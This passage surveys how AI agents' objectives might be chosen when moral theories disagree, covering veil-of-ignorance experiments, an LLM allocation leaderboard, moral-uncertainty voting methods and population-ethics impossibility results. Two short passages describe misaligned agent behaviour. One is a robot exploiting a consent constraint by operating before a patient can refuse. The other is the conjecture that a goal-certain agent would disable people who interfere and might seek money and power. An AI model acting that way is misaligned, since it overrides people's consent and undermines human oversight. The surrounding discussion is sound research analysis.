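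The alternative is to leave the constraint outside the objective, as Leben does with consent, and let the agent maximise over the remaining actions. Roff also suggests looking to constraints on an AI's actions, borrowing the philosopher J. L. Mackie's idea of devices for countering specific evils. This prevents the agent from trading the constraint off against other goals, but the agent can still do better on its objective by exploiting gaps in the constraint. For example, a robot that may not operate after a patient refuses could do better by operating before she has had time to answer.

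## How could an objective be chosen when people and theories disagree?

Utilitarians, prioritarians and Rawlsians may never agree, but a designer still has to give an agent something to maximise. The designer could ask the people affected, rely on a language model's judgement, make the agent hedge between theories, or leave the hardest comparisons open. None of these removes the disagreement, because each still involves contested choices, such as how to word a survey question, how to scale a moral theory's units, or what the agent should do when its objective doesn't rank the options.

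### Asking people behind a veil

Rawls predicted that people who didn't know their own position would choose to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the average. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) used five online studies with 2,508 participants to test whether such ignorance changes what people want from an AI assistant.

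Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer programs, which participants in most of the studies thought were people. The group's four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants expected a bonus for each tree harvested in their own field. They chose one of two instructions for an assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping whoever had the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Some participants chose before they knew which field they would have, and a control group chose afterwards.

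| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with bar charts and written instructions | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

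A ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged. For example, if half of a control group helped the disadvantaged, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent did so behind the veil. The 9.3 in study 1 is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

Study 5 used the same kind of bar charts without the written descriptions. It was about as large as study 1, which found a clear effect, so the wording probably matters. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to reason effectively about a moral principle that isn't described in words. Participants in study 5 still mentioned fairness more often behind the veil than in the control group, however. People may also infer from the word "disadvantaged" which answer would seem kind.

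They also asked participants to choose again from a new, randomly chosen field, where some people stood to lose from the instruction that had helped them before. In study 2, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept to that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the corresponding figures were only 29 and 33 per cent. This is some evidence that people still accept a choice made behind the veil once they know their position. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to their choice.

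Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness rather than risk. In study 1, by their measure, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5 per cent. However, participants explained their choice after making it and seeing the result, and someone who had helped the disadvantaged would naturally call that fair, whatever the original motive. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where there was nobody to be fair to, so caution or habit probably explains part of the result.

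### A guaranteed floor

These studies offered no option between the largest total and help for the worst-off, but earlier experiments did. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, put groups in conditions resembling Rawls's original position and tested whether they would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, and whether it would be the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report further experiments and compare them with replications in Poland. The groups mostly preferred a mixed principle, which maximizes average income provided nobody falls below a guaranteed floor.

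Suppose a group of four can choose between three distributions of income:

| Incomes | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 10, 20, 40) | 18 | 2 |
| (8, 10, 14, 20) | 13 | 8 |
| (9, 9, 10, 10) | 9.5 | 9 |

Someone who wants a floor of 7 chooses the middle row. If the middle row isn't available, they choose the bottom row, as a supporter of maximin would. Someone who wants a floor of 2 chooses the top row, as a supporter of the highest average would. An experiment that offers only the top and bottom rows can't identify people who want a floor, so the results of the two research programmes are compatible.

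The programmes also asked different questions. Weidinger and colleagues measured how much the veil changed people's choices, and a veil can lead people to give the worst-off more priority without accepting maximin. Their participants chose alone, and the basic version of the study took about 11 minutes. Groups that must agree unanimously have a reason to seek a compromise, and a floor is a natural one. Weidinger and colleagues themselves recommend testing floors for AI systems.

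A planner that works with visit counts can include a floor by adding one linear constraint for each person, although in general no single reward can express the floor. Even if people agree that there should be a floor, the designer still has to set its level, and in the example, floors of 7 and 2 lead to very different societies.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think philosophers have failed to settle what is fair because they reason alone. They argue that no single thinker can anticipate how a diverse group would balance its members' interests, so researchers should put real groups in conditions that encourage impartiality and see what the groups choose. They accept that experiments can only approximate those conditions. A more basic difficulty is that even an impartial group may be mistaken. Weidinger and colleagues say such evidence can inform a moral debate but not conclusively settle it.

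The stakes were also much lower than those Rawls had in mind, which included the risk of serfdom. The harvesting bonus in study 1 was at most £1.50. Both programmes also start with something to share out. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a distribution can be unjust if it takes from people what they have earned, however fair its pattern looks. To address this objection, Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied whether people still accept their group's principle after working and paying tax under it. The same question arises if one member of a group owns the AI assistant, which Weidinger and colleagues leave for future research.

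### Leaving it to a language model

If the designer gives no rule at all, a capable model will still allocate things somehow. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 language models do this. In each run, a model handed out questions in general knowledge or mathematics to 12 smaller models of varying ability. If the chosen recipient failed, the allocator could give the question to another. There were 63 sets of 50 questions, arranged so that the same recipients tended to do best throughout a set. After each turn, the allocator learned how it was doing on two measures:

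- Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, which depends on their length.
- Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient has had, so 1 means equal numbers.

The overall score multiplies the two. (The averages below don't multiply exactly, probably because Shi and colleagues calculated the score for each run first.)

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
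|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose a recipient at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning, where "utilitarian" means getting the most correct answers for the cost. The models did distribute tasks much less equally than a random choice would have. But Shi and colleagues treat tasks as job opportunities and measure a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks received. On that measure, any allocation of 100 tasks produces the same total welfare, so a utilitarian who cared only about the recipients would be indifferent to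 how the tasks were divided.

The models weren't very good at maximising efficiency either. The simple rule in the last row was nearly twice as efficient as the best of them. Grok 4 scored 0.619 on fairness and 34.9 on efficiency, both worse than the rule of choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks. So some of the inequality looks like poor judgement rather than a moral preference. Shi and colleagues found that several models relied too much on the ability ratings they received at the start and too little on the recipients' results. The experiment also kept only the three most recent turns in the allocator's input, which may have made it hard to track who had been left out.

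The leaning was easy to change. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's explanation to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also gave ten models prompts that promised rewards for equality, threatened penalties for inequality, cited evidence in favour of fairness, or presented fairness as a value in itself. Promises and threats raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by about 7 and 6 points respectively. Appeals to evidence and values raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02. The effects varied a lot between models. Threats raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, while promises lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's by 0.09.

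All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Even if every model agreed, that wouldn't justify leaving the choice to a model, since they could all make the same bad choice. If a threat or a length limit changes who gets the work, whoever writes the prompt is partly choosing the objective, perhaps without realising it.

### Hedging between theories

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could let each one influence the agent in proportion to its credence, meaning the probability that the theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe how to do this in reinforcement learning. If Wᵢ is the value that theory i gives an action and Cᵢ is its credence, the reward is

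R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + … + CₙWₙ

Weighting theories by credence works only if their values are on a common scale. Suppose an agent has credence c in utilitarianism and 1 − c in maximin, and has to choose between utilities of (1, 9) and (4, 4) for two people. If utilitarianism scores outcomes by their total, it favours (1, 9) by 10 to 8, while maximin favours (4, 4) by 4 to 1. The agent chooses (1, 9) if 2c is more than 3(1 − c), so c has to be above 60 per cent. If utilitarianism scores outcomes by their average, it favours (1, 9) by only 5 to 4, and c has to be above 75 per cent. With a fixed number of people, the total and the average represent the same moral theory, but using the total gives that theory more influence.

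Using the average also makes the compromise between two people's welfare a case of generalised Gini welfare, with a weight of 1 − c/2 on the worse-off person. At c = 75 per cent that weight is 5/8, the point at which Gini welfare switches between the same two outcomes. An agent that hedges between utilitarianism and maximin can therefore behave exactly like one that is certain of an intermediate theory.

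The scales are harder to compare when one of the theories isn't about welfare. Ecoffet and Lehman use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. They score utilitarianism by the number of people harmed, so diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. In their example of deontology, a rule-based theory, diverting is worth −1, because the agent then causes the harm, and doing nothing is worth 0. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if X is more than 2. If diverting is worth −10 under deontology, X has to be more than 11. Both versions of deontology rank the actions the same way, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between −1 and −10.

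### Giving theories votes

Philosophers have proposed treating the theories like voters. Ecoffet and Lehman describe Ted Lockhart's proposal to give every theory's scores the same maximum and minimum, much like scoring everyone's utilities from 0 to 1. William MacAskill proposed giving every theory's scores the same variance instead, and using the Borda count for theories that only rank actions.

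A simpler method is to pick a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and do what it recommends. Ecoffet and Lehman reject this because it never compromises. If three actions are worth 0, 99 and 100 under one theory, and 100, 99 and 0 under another, the agent never takes the middle action, although it is worth 99 under both. Repeated random choice is also dangerous. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent recommends shutting down the internet forever. After 1,000 independent draws, there is a 63 per cent chance that the agent will have done it.

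They tested two other methods in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. In Nash voting, which is different from Nash welfare, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the whole run. At each step, the agent takes the action with the most votes, weighted by the credence in each theory. With only one decision, each learner uses all its votes on it, so the theory with the higher credence wins regardless of how many people are on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the learners saved some votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

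Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each theory's votes directly:

1. For each theory, it works out how much better or worse each action is than the average action in that situation.
2. It divides these differences by their typical size for that theory (the standard deviation) across the situations the agent meets.
3. It multiplies the results by the theory's credence, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.

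Suppose the trolley threatens 2 people half the time and 10 people the other half. The utilitarian vote for diverting it is then about 0.16 for 2 people and 1.41 for 10, while the deontological vote against is always 1. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley only when it threatens 10 people. Multiplying all of deontology's values by 10 would not change this result, because step 2 cancels out the multiplication.

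Variance voting can also choose a compromise. In another test, the agent can push a man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people. These options score −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Under Nash voting, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, apart from some minor training errors. Under variance voting, it diverted the trolley when its credences in the two theories were close.

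However, the result can depend on an option that neither theory recommends. Suppose the agent has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and the trolley always threatens 10 people, so the agent diverts it. Now suppose there is also a button that causes a disaster, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The disaster is so bad under utilitarianism that the difference between 1 and 10 victims is small by comparison. The agent now does nothing, and would divert the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeded 77 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their tests, where Nash voting avoided it. They don't say which of their methods is best, and they expect Arrow's theorem to rule out a method with every desirable property.

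The tests also exposed an error that occurs only in sequential decisions. In one version, the agent has to lie to the man's guard before it can push the man. Ordinary Q-learning calculates the utilitarian value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. The agent therefore often lied, but then deontology won the second vote and the agent didn't push him. This outcome is no better than doing nothing under either theory, and it is worse under deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided the error by valuing each action according to what the agent would actually do next under the compromise.

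The researchers invented the values in these experiments, so the results show how the methods behave but not whether they lead to good decisions. A real designer would also have to find the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey, but survey results would again depend on the wording and the choice of options.

### Looking back from every outcome

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) combine theories without putting them on a common scale or giving them credences. They adapt the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against the decision if, according to some theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice given what the agent knew at the time.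 Because of the second condition, bad luck alone doesn't count against a decision.

In one example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret not having tried to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the research was still worth trying.

Their algorithm first searches for every policy that no other policy beats on all the theories, and discards any that would exceed a budget for non-moral costs. It then compares the possible outcomes of the remaining policies. For each policy, it adds up, over all the theories, the probability of an outcome to which the theory has a valid objection. It picks the policy with the lowest sum as the least objectionable, and breaks ties by lowest non-moral cost. Users can also rank the theories, in which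 case a theory's objection to a policy doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favours that policy.

The main test is an old problem about two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and can wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In a short version, the delivery is two hours away and Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying each hour he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both survive, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death is worth −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5.

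Suppose the theories are utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing, ranked equally. If Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.84, and each time he dies a utilitarian can object that stealing was the better choice and might have saved both him and Carla. If he steals, he is certain to break the rule. Waiting therefore scores 0.84 for objectionability and stealing scores 1, so the method favors waiting. But stealing would still score 1 if it were guaranteed to save Hal at no risk to Carla, and the method would still favor waiting. It avoids comparing the theories' scales by ignoring how serious each objection is.

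Splitting a theory in two also changes the result. If the designer lists two versions of utilitarianism that agree about this case, waiting scores 1.68 and Hal should steal. Ecoffet and Lehman designed their voting rules to keep nearly identical theories from gaining influence this way.

Kolker and colleagues' experiments used a longer version with a 200-minute wait, in steps of 10 minutes. Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step without insulin, might be caught on the way to Carla's house, and can leave money for what he takes. They scored Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories:

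| Theories | Policy chosen | Sum of objections |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Both equally, with a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

The rule against stealing had little effect in the last row, partly because Hal has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving the first two steps and so can seldom steal. The algorithm solved each version in under a tenth of a second, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time. The algorithm's running time can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

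### Four conditions that can't all hold

In every approach so far, the agent ends up with a complete ranking of its options. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an agent shouldn't have one when making high-stakes decisions. The argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. These comparisons matter for any system whose decisions affect who will live, such as one that allocates a health service's money.

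The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind. The simplest in Eckersley's paper says that no ranking satisfies four conditions at once. To see why, consider four possible worlds:

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 | 1 |
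| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | 3 |

Each condition compares two of them:

- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a world worse. So B is at least as good as A.
- Inequality aversion: if enough people are at the bottom, an equal world slightly above their level is at least as good. So C is at least as good as B. (If a million people aren't enough, a larger number will do.)
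- Egalitarian dominance: of two equal worlds of the same size, the one where everybody is better off is better. So D is better than C.
- Quality: some world where everyone has very high welfare is at least as good as any world, however large, where lives are barely worth living. If A is such a world and 3 counts as barely worth living, A is at least as good as D.

The first three conditions together imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the last one. Maximising the total means giving up the quality condition. Maximising the average or the minimum means giving up dominance addition, because both fall sharply from A to B even though everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.

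Some philosophers accept that one of the conditions is false. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system when there is so little agreement about which condition to give up. Learning the objective from people or compromising between theories doesn't avoid the problem if the result is a single ranking of every world, because any such ranking has to violate one of the conditions.

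### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley proposes two alternatives. One is a partial ordering, in which one world can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. In a cycle like this, at least two of the comparisons must be left undecided. If only the comparison between A and D were undecided, the other three would settle it by implying that D is better.

The other is to give each comparison a probability, so an agent might be 70 per cent sure that B is better than A. Every complete ranking of the four worlds violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. However the agent divides its confidence, at least one condition therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. For a longer cycle of n + 1 conditions, this minimum falls to 1/(n + 1).

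Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents would be safer if they were uncertain about their goals. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one would be more tolerant. But money and power help with most goals, so an agent that isn't sure which goal is right may still want both.

An uncertain agent still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, and treating the open options as equally good. Each of these is itself a decision rule and can have bad results.

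Suppose the agent doesn't rank A against B or D, and may switch between any two plans as long as the new one isn't definitely worse. It can then switch from D to A and later from A to B, ending up with a plan it ranks below D. To avoid this, it has to remember which plans it has turned down. A similar problem can arise with probabilities. If the agent thinks each of the four conditions is 75 per cent likely to hold and always moves to the world that is more likely to be better, it can go from A to B to C to D and back to A.

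### Offering people a set of policies

The agent could also work out several good policies and let people choose. The first stage of Kolker and colleagues' algorithm produces such a set. In the longer insulin problem, it found eight policies, or four with a budget added, and a person could look through these without the second stage. Some of the algorithms for learning fair policies also produce many policies from one round of training.

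Asking people to choose among policies has an advantage over asking them to choose a principle, because they can see what each policy would do in the case at hand. Someone who likes maximin in the abstract may reject it on learning that it would make one patient lose 40 units of welfare so that another could gain 1.

But somebody has to decide which policies go into the set. Kolker and colleagues warn that their problems can have very many undominated policies, and that a smaller set, such as the policies that are best for some weighted sum, might leave out the least objectionable one. If the people choosing disagree, they need a voting rule, which brings back Arrow's theorem and the question of how strongly each person feels.

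Sometimes there is also no time to ask. Suppose Ana and Ben's shopping assistant can't decide between Ana's favourite dessert, Ben's favourite and the plain cake. Neither Ana nor Ben answers its message, and the shop is about to close. If the assistant does nothing when it is unsure, they get no dessert and a utility of 0 each, which is worse for both of them than the cake.
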